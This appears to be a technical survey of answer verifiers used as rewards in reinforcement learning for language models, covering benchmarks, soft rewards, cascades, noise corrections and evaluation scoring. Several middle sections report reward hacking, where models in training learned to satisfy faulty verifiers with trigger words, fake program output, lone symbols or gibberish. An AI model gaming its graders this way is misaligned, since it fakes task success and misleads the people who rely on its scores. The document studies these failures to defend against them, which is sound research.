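*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a separate benchmark with the same name as Li and colleagues'. Its standard set has 1,000 questions whose answers are numbers, expressions, options or free text. Each question comes with one right and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every label. A harder set contains 1,000 responses on which five language models had split three to two.

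| Verifier | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

The first row shows the scores of a program that rejects everything, which follow from the share of wrong responses in each set. On the hard set, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B barely beat it. Qwen3-32B's low score is partly a result of how Yan and colleagues chose the responses. It was one of the five models used to choose them, and when five judges split three to two, they can't be right more than 60% of the time on average.

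The smallest xVerify model scored 95.5% on Chen and colleagues' own test of unfamiliar questions but only 82.5% on the standard set here. Developers who adopt a trained judge should therefore test it on their own questions and responses.

Judges also rely heavily on the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the standard set fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, because the model had to work out whether an answer was right instead of comparing it with the reference. Even with the reference, judges made some of the same mistakes as rule-based checkers, rejecting correct answers that listed values in a different order or needed simplifying.

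Having a judge reason before its verdict helped little in several of these studies. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy slightly on one of Chen and colleagues' test sets and lowered it slightly on the other. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found no improvement for judges from two model families. Some models need to reason first, however. When Li and colleagues limited verdicts to 8 tokens, the Qwen3 models returned no valid verdict. With 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B reached 91.1% and the larger Qwen3-32B reached 84.7%.

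A verifier's high accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't guarantee that it will provide a good reward. Yan and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using five verifiers. Verifiers with high benchmark scores generally produced larger improvements, while weak ones could make the model worse than it was before training.

### Soft rewards

A verdict of yes or no hides how uncertain the verifier was. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used the verifier's probability as the reward instead. Their verifier reads the question x, the reference a and only the last line of the response, y_T. It must output 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the soft reward is

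$$r = \frac{\pi_\phi(1 \mid x, a, y_T)}{\pi_\phi(0 \mid x, a, y_T) + \pi_\phi(1 \mid x, a, y_T)}$$

If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.72 to 1 and 0.18 to 0, with the rest on other tokens, the soft reward is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. Sampling a verdict from 1 and 0 in the same proportions would give 1 in 80% of cases, so the soft reward equals the average sampled verdict. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, using the soft reward instead of a sampled verdict removes the noise from sampling the verdict without changing the expected update.

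Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on university exam questions with short free-text answers, in subjects from medicine to law. They compared exact matching with a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on 160,000 verdicts from the larger Qwen2.5-72B. REINFORCE and RLOO are older training methods that, unlike GRPO, don't divide by the spread of a group's rewards.

| Training method | Exact match | Model verdict, 0 or 1 | Soft reward |
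|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 25.0% | 30.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which the verifier had learned, also graded this test. Su and colleagues found that its grades agreed closely with those of GPT-4o and, on 500 responses, with those of people. Even so, any quirk the verifier picked up from Qwen2.5-72B would raise both the reward and the test score. On five mathematics benchmarks outside the training data, the model trained with RLOO and soft rewards beat the one trained with exact matching by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.7 points on the examination questions.

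Soft rewards also depend on how the verifier distributes its probability. When the researchers used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the verifier, without verifier training, the trained model's accuracy fell from 15.0% before training to 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO. They suggest that small models give correct answers too low a probability, even when their yes-or-no verdicts would be right. With GRPO and the same verifier, accuracy rose to 27.1%. GRPO may have done better because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so halving every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

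That division causes a different problem when all the answers are right. Suppose the four baker responses all end in 39, with slightly different wording, and the verifier gives them 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. If the verifier gave only 0 or 1, all four would get 1 and the group would produce no update. With soft rewards, the advantages are +0.90, −0.30, +0.90 and −1.51. The reward no longer depends only on the final answer, and GRPO strongly discourages a correct response because its score was one or two percentage points lower than the others. Rounding probabilities near 0 or 1, or skipping groups with very little spread, would prevent this.

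### Rules first, then a model

TinyV and Prime Verifier form a cascade, in which a cheap verifier handles most answers and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Let a and b be the false negative and false positive rates of the rules, and m and q those of the model. If the model is consulted after every rejection, and its error rates are the same on rejected answers as on others, the cascade's rates are

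$$\text{false negative rate} = a\,m, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = b + (1-b)\,q$$

A correct answer fails only if both verifiers reject it, but a wrong answer passes if either accepts it. Suppose that the rules reject 20% of correct answers and accept 1% of wrong ones, while the model rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. For 10,000 responses, the expected errors are:

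| Correct responses | Verifier | False negatives | False positives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Rules | 600 | 70 | 670 |
| 3,000 | Model | 300 | 140 | 440 |
| 3,000 | Cascade | 60 | 209 | 269 |
| 500 | Rules | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| 500 | Model | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| 500 | Cascade | 10 | 283 | 293 |

The cascade makes the fewest errors when 30% of responses are correct and the most when 5% are. If p is the share of correct responses, the cascade beats the rules when p·a(1−m) is greater than (1−p)(1−b)q, and beats the model when p(1−a)m is greater than (1−p)b(1−q). It is therefore riskier on very hard questions, where the model must judge many wrong answers and can recover few correct ones. Real error rates may also be higher than the formula gives, because the rules have already accepted the easy matches.

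Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tried using their encoder only when the search for "Final answer:" failed. If 20% of a model's responses fail to parse, this cuts the encoder's work to a fifth. But accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 90.5% on multiple choice and from 73.0% to 75.2% on passages, while the encoder alone reached 97.7% and 89.2%. Most of the errors came from comparing answers that the search had found, and the encoder was not used on those.

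Running the model on every answer the rules reject, as TinyV does, fixes many of these comparison errors but keeps all of the rules' false positives. If a loose tolerance accepts 10,001 for 10,000, or symbolic algebra accepts x²−2x+1 as its own factorisation, the model never checks the answer. A developer can also send accepted answers to a model, but this takes more compute, and the model may reject correct answers that the rules had accepted. Li and colleagues recommend a sequence of this stricter kind, with a lenient general model followed by a specialised verifier, but did not test it.

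## What a verifier's mistakes do to training

Suppose a model answers the baker question eight times. Four responses are right but write the answer as "39", "39.0", "39 rolls" and "thirty-nine". The other four are wrong. The advantages depend on whether the verifier normalises answers:

| Responses | Advantage with normalisation | Advantage with exact string match |
|---|---|---|
| "39" | +1 | +2.65 |
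| "39.0", "39 rolls", "thirty-nine" | +1 each | −0.38 each |
| Four wrong answers | −1 each | −0.38 each |

With exact matching, three of the four right answers get the same advantage as the wrong ones, so the update makes those three less likely. The advantages of the four right answers still add up to +1.51, compared with +4 with normalisation. The model would therefore still learn to answer 39, but more slowly, and it would learn to write it as "39".

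### How errors weaken the signal

Let α be the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. Assume for now that errors are random, so every wrong response has the same chance α of passing and every right one has the same chance β of failing. Right responses then earn 1 − β on average and wrong ones earn α. The difference is

$$J = (1 - \beta) - \alpha = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

This quantity is called Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference in reward between right and wrong responses matters, and errors multiply that difference by J. In the example above, α is 0 and β is 3/4, so J is 0.25. Before division by the standard deviation, the right responses' advantages add up to 0.5 instead of 2.

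The division changes the factor, as Gupta and Joshi note in their survey. If p is the model's true pass rate and groups are large, the signal that remains is

$$s = J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \alpha + Jp$$

where q is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. In the example this gives 0.38, which matches 1.51 divided by 4.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, measured both error rates on MATH-500 for a rule-based checker and a language model judge. The last two columns apply the formula to their rates:

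| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J | Signal left at p = 50% | Signal left at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 90% | 94% |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 51% | 23% |

The judge does much worse on hard questions. When only 5% of responses are right, it accepts about 36% of all responses, and nearly nine in ten of the accepted ones are wrong.

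*Rate or Fate?*, a theoretical analysis of GRPO with noisy rewards, finds that the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise mainly changes how long this takes. If J is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

Experiments with random errors are broadly consistent with this. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Although this made J only 0.2, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. When they reversed half the rewards, which makes J zero, the model did not learn.

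Even when a verifier's errors are random, J doesn't fully determine how well the model trains. Gupta and Joshi report a test on programming tasks in which two noisy verifiers both had a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 with a correct verifier.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, training can compensate for them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways. The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward r̃ with

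$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

With the judge's rates from the table, an accepted response gets +1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. A right response passes 83.8% of the time, so its average reward is 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1. A wrong response averages 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, although any single reward can be far off. The gap between the rewards for acceptance and rejection is 1/J, so the noise grows as the verifier gets worse.

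The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, β. It gives accepted responses a weight of β and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − β), so that right responses average zero and wrong ones average less than zero. With the rule checker's rate of 10.4%, the weights are +0.104 and −0.896. A right response passes 89.6% of the time, so its average is 0.896 × 0.104 − 0.104 × 0.896 = 0. A wrong response averages −J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Lowering the probability of only wrong responses has the same average effect as rewarding right ones, because probabilities must add up to 1.

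To estimate β during training, Cai and colleagues send about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small language model. Either correction must come after GRPO normalises the rewards. The backward correction, for example, only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation would undo it if it came first.

In a test with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the improvement over a plain rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

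Both corrections assume that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where this assumption fails. Researchers replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give, and the forward correction didn't help even with the true error rates. An average error rate doesn't identify which mistakes the faulty answer key rewards. Nobody has yet tested either correction on false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

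### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some feature of the response, such as a word or a format, so the model can learn to produce that feature. The model can't cause or avoid random errors, because they don't depend on what the response contains.

To compare the two kinds, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the right answer. They then added errors to the verifier on purpose. Training lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four responses per question. Afterwards they tested each model on 500 new sums:

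| Verifier during training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
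| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting half of OLMo's right answers at random left it 13.5 points behind after the same number of steps. Egashira and colleagues describe random errors as a delay that leaves final performance similar, which understates the harm to OLMo. Rejecting right answers because they contained a bracket barely hurt performance, since the model soon stopped using the bracket.

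Systematic false positives did far more damage. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Most groups then produced no update, and the model stopped improving while many of its answers were still only approximately right.

The two trigger words had very different effects because of what the models wrote after them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened its response with that word and then did the sum as usual. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, made up its output, and boxed that number. For the sum above, it answered −33.05 instead of 79.637.

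#### Predicting the damage

To measure whether a trigger tends to accompany good work, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. If S is the set of responses that contain trigger t, and A* is the advantage each would have received from a correct verifier, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that responses containing the trigger are right more often than others to the same questions. The researchers trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

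| Phrase | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

When "reason step by" earned a reward, the model learned to repeat the prompt, which contains those words, and never answer. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model stopped using it and learned to do the sums. Each phrase had only one training run, so the boundary between a harmless trigger and a disastrous one is uncertain.

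Training can't reinforce a word the model never writes. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during the run, so a verifier fault that rewarded the word had no effect on it. The false reward must also be reliable for models to learn to exploit it. When "python" earned it only half the time, they didn't learn to, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier.

#### Tolerances that reward near misses

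A verifier that makes fewer mistakes at the start of training doesn't guarantee a better result. Egashira and colleagues kept only one side of the tolerance interval, so that the verifier accepted answers slightly too high but not too low, or the reverse. This verifier made fewer mistakes than the symmetric one on the untrained model's answers, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because errors on both sides roughly cancel, while a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the model's answers in one direction.

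The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model was more sensitive to tolerances than the others. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 10⁻⁴, where it plateaued. The cascade that Xin audited uses this tolerance. The model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding near misses gave it little reason to get the last digits right.

#### Avoiding false negatives

At the other extreme, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every response in English, which at first meant almost every response. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. OLMo got past the check by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models were rewarded only when the answer was also correct, so they still had to learn to solve the maths problems.

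This works only if the model sometimes produces an acceptable answer. If a verifier rejects every answer in some field, such as chemistry, the model gets no signal there.

#### Using a correct verifier some of the time

An accurate verifier may be too expensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating between a correct verifier and a faulty one. Using the correct verifier once every ten steps was enough that the errors that had stopped progress only delayed it. For "python", preventing a collapse required using the correct verifier every second step.

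The models usually kept the trigger anyway and also learned to answer correctly, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and the updates came almost entirely from the correct verifier.

These experiments used one kind of arithmetic and verifiers with planted faults. The pattern was the same with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and with two other training algorithms. But real verifiers have many faults, and nobody knows in advance which of them a model will learn to exploit.

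### Rule-based and model-based verifiers in real training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers' naturally occurring mistakes. They first measured recall (1 − β), the share of right answers that a verifier accepts. The responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples.

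| Rule-based verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The first four columns cover collections of mathematics questions used for training. At least 98% of the answers each verifier accepted were correct, so nearly all the errors were false negatives. For example, one verifier rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4. On science questions, two of the three verifiers rejected more than half the correct answers.

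Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only the stronger models can solve, because the answers to those questions are more complicated to compare. A verifier that works well early in training could therefore become less reliable as the model improves.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DeepScaleR. With Math-Verify as the only verifier, the model's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0%. In a second run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rechecked every answer that Math-Verify rejected. This hybrid verifier raised the best average to 57.3% but lengthened training by 25.7%. TinyV, which works in the same way, produced a similar gain.

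False negatives do more harm in science, where rule-based checking rejects more correct answers. The model scored 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, after training on science questions with Math-Verify as the only verifier. Adding a trained model verifier raised the score to 45.0%.

#### When the reward rose and accuracy fell

Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the small reviewing model on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62%. Its precision, the share of its approvals that were correct, rose from 68% to 73%.

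Training against it went well at first. GPT-4o marked the responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint to track true accuracy. After about 450 steps, the verifier's reward rose sharply but the GPT-4o score did not, and the GPT-4o score then fell steeply. The model had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier would often accept.

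This verifier was exploited even though it was given only the question, the reference and the extracted answer, so hiding the working from a model-based verifier isn't enough to prevent this. Checking that the extracted answer looks like an answer would stop a lone brace, but wouldn't catch every exploit.

The best checkpoint from this run scored 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from rules alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the model finished at 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

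Could the researchers have predicted which verifier would fail? They tested several with fake answers of 13 kinds, including these:

| Model-based verifier | Accepts an empty symbol | Accepts gibberish | Accepts a persuasive opening | Exploited in training on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, not fine-tuned | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | no |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | yes |
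| General-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | no |

The test shows weaknesses in all three, but it wouldn't have identified the one that failed. Fine-tuning halved the rate at which the small model accepted gibberish, but the model in training still exploited gibberish. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model they trained was too weak to find the faults in the original version. A stronger model or a longer run might have exposed them.

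One of the xVerify judges, which return a verdict without writing out their reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the fake answers in each category Huang and colleagues highlight. In training, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o score. The researchers recommend verifiers of this type because they produce no intermediate reasoning that a fake answer could distort, but the recommendation rests on one training run.

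#### Other exploits and defences

Gupta and Joshi collect similar cases. In one, a model trained against a language model judge ended up responding with only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. In another, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

In that second case, training the judge to reject the known exploits reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. However, a new search still found exploits that the improved judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

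Another option is to learn only from the verifier's reliable verdicts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers verifiers whose rejections are nearly always right but whose acceptances are often wrong. For instance, a program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still contain a bug. The method treats rejected responses as reliable counterexamples and accepted ones as unlabelled.

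How much a model can learn this way depends on what share of wrong responses the verifier catches. Public tests for code caught 82% to 91%, but a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13%. The method also doesn't suit the rule-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues measured, because those have the opposite weakness, with reliable acceptances but unreliable rejections.

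### Why studies seem to disagree

Gupta and Joshi found that differences in the kind of error explain most of the disagreement between researchers who concluded that a rough verifier is good enough and those who concluded that noisy rewards are destructive. Random errors mainly slow training. Errors that a model can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that a model can't trigger, such as mistakes in the answer key, gradually reduce accuracy.

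Training lost 1.5 points of accuracy when 10% of the reference answers were mistakes that the model itself often made, and 9.8 points when all of them were. A wrong reference answer of this kind rewards the same mistake each time the question appears, so these errors don't average out as random ones do.

The damage from errors also depends on whether they affect single responses or whole groups. In one comparison, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of normal, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Part of the reason may be groups in which every response earns the same reward. These groups produce no update, even if every reward is reversed, but reversing only one reward produces a mistaken update.

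Papers also disagree about whether more computation can make up for noise. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that it can if J is positive. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation. But the theory mainly concerns how long training lasts, while the test used the extra computation to generate more responses per question, which averages out the noise in each update but doesn't add updates.

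The effect of errors also depends on the training set-up. In one set of experiments, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drifting from the original model and no clipping, which is GRPO's usual limit on each update. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the drift penalty can keep a model from reaching full accuracy however long it trains, because it opposes a reward that errors have weakened.

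#### Gains that don't come from the reward

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause: training may strengthen habits the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time, while a Llama model did so less than 4% of the time.

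Lv and colleagues' model reached 72% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. But the same model also passed 70% when they rewarded typical reasoning phrases without checking the answer, which weakens the evidence that training tolerates noise. A high final score doesn't show that the model learned much from the noisy verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30% of the questions, although the rewards' J was higher (0.4 rather than 0.2).

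Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is much less certain how well other models train with a faulty verifier.

### Rewarding the format itself

A model in training also adapts to where the verifier looks for the answer. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to append a box because Math-Verify looked for one. This is useful when the box contains the model's real answer, but a model that has mostly learned the format can appear to have improved at the task.

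A small open experiment separates the two effects. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on 100 GSM8K questions, with eight responses to each, and was asked to put its answers between tags. When only correct answers inside the tags earned a reward, measured accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while the share of responses that used the tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Accuracy among tagged responses, which is the first figure divided by the second, rose only from about 24% to 30%. If it had stayed at 24%, wider use of the tags alone would have raised measured accuracy to about 21%, so roughly two thirds of the apparent gain came from formatting.

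In another run, the reward was 1 for using the tags and 0 otherwise, whatever the answer:

| Training step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in the right format | 0.438 | 0.968 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy | 0.228 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.025 |

Most of the drop in accuracy happened in the first 20 steps, while the model was learning the format. During that time, wrong answers in tags had a positive advantage and right answers without tags had a negative one. Once every response used the tags, all the rewards were equal, so they could not restore the lost accuracy.

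The fall is large and consistent across five measurements. However, accuracy was measured by taking the last number in each response, so extraction errors could explain some of the decline if the model had started adding numbers after its answer. The result may also be specific to such a small model. In a larger experiment, rewarding only the presence of a box led to a MATH-500 score about 9 points lower than training on correct answers did, a much smaller loss.

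Combining the two rewards avoided the collapse. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, use of the tags rose from 39.0% to 83.8% and accuracy from 25.8% to 32.5%. In GRPO, however, a small weight on format doesn't always limit its influence. If all eight answers are wrong and four use the tags, the rewards are 0.3 and 0, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. Format then has as much influence as correctness would have had. The weights matter only when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

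#### The most accurate extractor as a reward

The same experiment tested whether the extraction rule that measures accuracy best also makes the best reward. It compared reading only the tags, taking the last number, and accepting a response if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 500 responses and identified the real final answer in each. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, shows how well each rule matched those judgements. After the model was trained with each rule as the reward, Claude also marked its answers to 50 test questions at temperature 0.

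| Extraction rule | F1 score | Accuracy after training, marked by Claude | Accuracy in random sampling, last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 46% | 26.5% |
| Right number anywhere | 0.813 | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 0.938 | 32% | 32.5% |
| Tags only | 0.473 | 48% | 28.2% |

The last-number rule matched the real answers best, but the model trained with it had the lowest accuracy in Claude's marking. The experimenter read the responses and found ordinary arithmetic mistakes, with no sign that the model had exploited the rule. One suggested explanation is that GRPO improves randomly sampled responses on average, which doesn't necessarily improve the single response the model gives at temperature 0.

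Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The difference between 46% and 32% is seven questions out of 50. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 33 points to a gain of 5. Each rule also had only one training run, and a different random seed could change the order. With random sampling, the model trained with the last-number rule improved and came second, although that measurement favours this model because it uses the same rule to score answers.

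The experiment therefore can't show that accurate extractors make poor rewards. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier is better evidence that an accurate verifier can make a poor reward, because they tracked true accuracy throughout a long run. To catch this kind of failure, a developer needs to check the model's own responses during training with a second measure of accuracy that isn't used in the reward.

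## How the verifier changes reported accuracy

A second measure of accuracy also needs a verifier, as does every published benchmark score. Researchers can isolate the effect of the choice of verifier by marking the same saved responses under different rules.

### One set of responses, three scores

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post from May 2026, describes this test for two Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode. Each model wrote eight responses to every problem in MATH-500 and in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and three verifiers marked them:

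- The "Answer:" verifier searches the last 300 characters for "Answer:", tidies the notation by fixed rules and compares strings.
- The fallback verifier does the same, but takes the contents of `\boxed{}` if it finds no "Answer:" line.
- Math-Verify uses its own extraction rules and compares answers with computer algebra.

| Model | Test | "Answer:" only | With box fallback | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
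| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the box fallback adds 59.60 points. Only the extraction rule changes, so the gain comes from matching answers that the "Answer:" verifier never found. Math-Verify adds another 18.20 points, which the post attributes to recognising equivalent answers. For example, string comparison rejected 0.5 for 1/2. Extraction accounts for about three quarters of the total 77.8-point gain.

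The cause of the 18.20-point gain is less certain, because Math-Verify also extracts answers differently. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers and algebraic equivalence rarely matters, Math-Verify adds only 1.25 to 3.33 points. This suggests that equivalence explains most of the gain on MATH-500, although an extraction fault that affects only complicated expressions would produce the same pattern. Some of the extra answers that Math-Verify accepts may also be wrong. One of the post's examples is x²−2x+1 for (x−1)², which should fail if the question asked for a factorisation.

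The choice of verifier changes which model scores higher. On MATH-500, the larger model leads by 16.5 points under the "Answer:" verifier, but the smaller one leads by 6.4 points under the fallback and by 1.8 under Math-Verify.

Extraction can matter almost as much when the answers are plain numbers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases and equals signs gave only 54.59%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

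### When the prompt and the model's training disagree

The "Answer:" verifier gave such low scores because the models had two conflicting conventions. The prompt, which came with DAPO's training data, specified a last line beginning "Answer:", while Qwen3 had earlier been trained to put final answers in a box. The models sometimes did both, but often gave only the boxed answer.

Sang, Xu and colleagues, from the same group, tested this conflict with the reasoning mode off in an earlier post, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*. They gave four Qwen3 models the same problems and asked for a boxed answer, asked for an "Answer:" line, or gave no format instruction. On MATH-500, scores without a format instruction were within 2.1 points of scores with the boxing instruction, so boxing is the models' default. Asking for an "Answer:" line and searching only for that line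 lowered scores by 20 to 42 points.

They then counted the responses that had the right answer in a box but failed the "Answer:" search. These are the results for the three tests combined, with the last column calculated from the separate test scores:

| Model | "Answer:" score | Right answers missed in a box | Score with these added | Score when asked for a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 18.1% | 53.7% | 74.7% |
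| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 9.5% | 64.8% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.5% | 3.9% | 52.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.4% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 76.1% |

The larger models followed the unfamiliar instruction more often but still scored about 25 points lower with it than when asked for a box. Sang and colleagues think the instruction itself makes the reasoning worse. However, the set-ups used exact string matching for "Answer:" lines and a separate equivalence function for boxes. String matching would reject a correct answer in unexpected notation, so some of the remaining gap may come from notation rather than reasoning.

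### A gain or a loss, depending on the verifier

The group noticed the problem while developing CRISP, a method for shortening a model's reasoning. CRISP trains a model, without an answer key, to imitate the responses it gives when told to be concise. After 100 steps, Qwen3-8B's typical response to a MATH-500 problem had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The model also more often used the "Answer:" line and plain notation, such as 1/2 instead of `\dfrac{1}{2}`.

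| Model | Verifier | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Answer:" only | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | With box fallback | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Answer:" only | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | With box fallback | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | Math-Verify | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.53 |

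Most of Qwen3-8B's 66-point gain under the "Answer:" verifier must come from the model putting its answer where the verifier can extract it. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes the gain to the plainer notation, but the fallback verifier compares strings in the same way, and Qwen3-8B's score under it rose by only 7.55 points.

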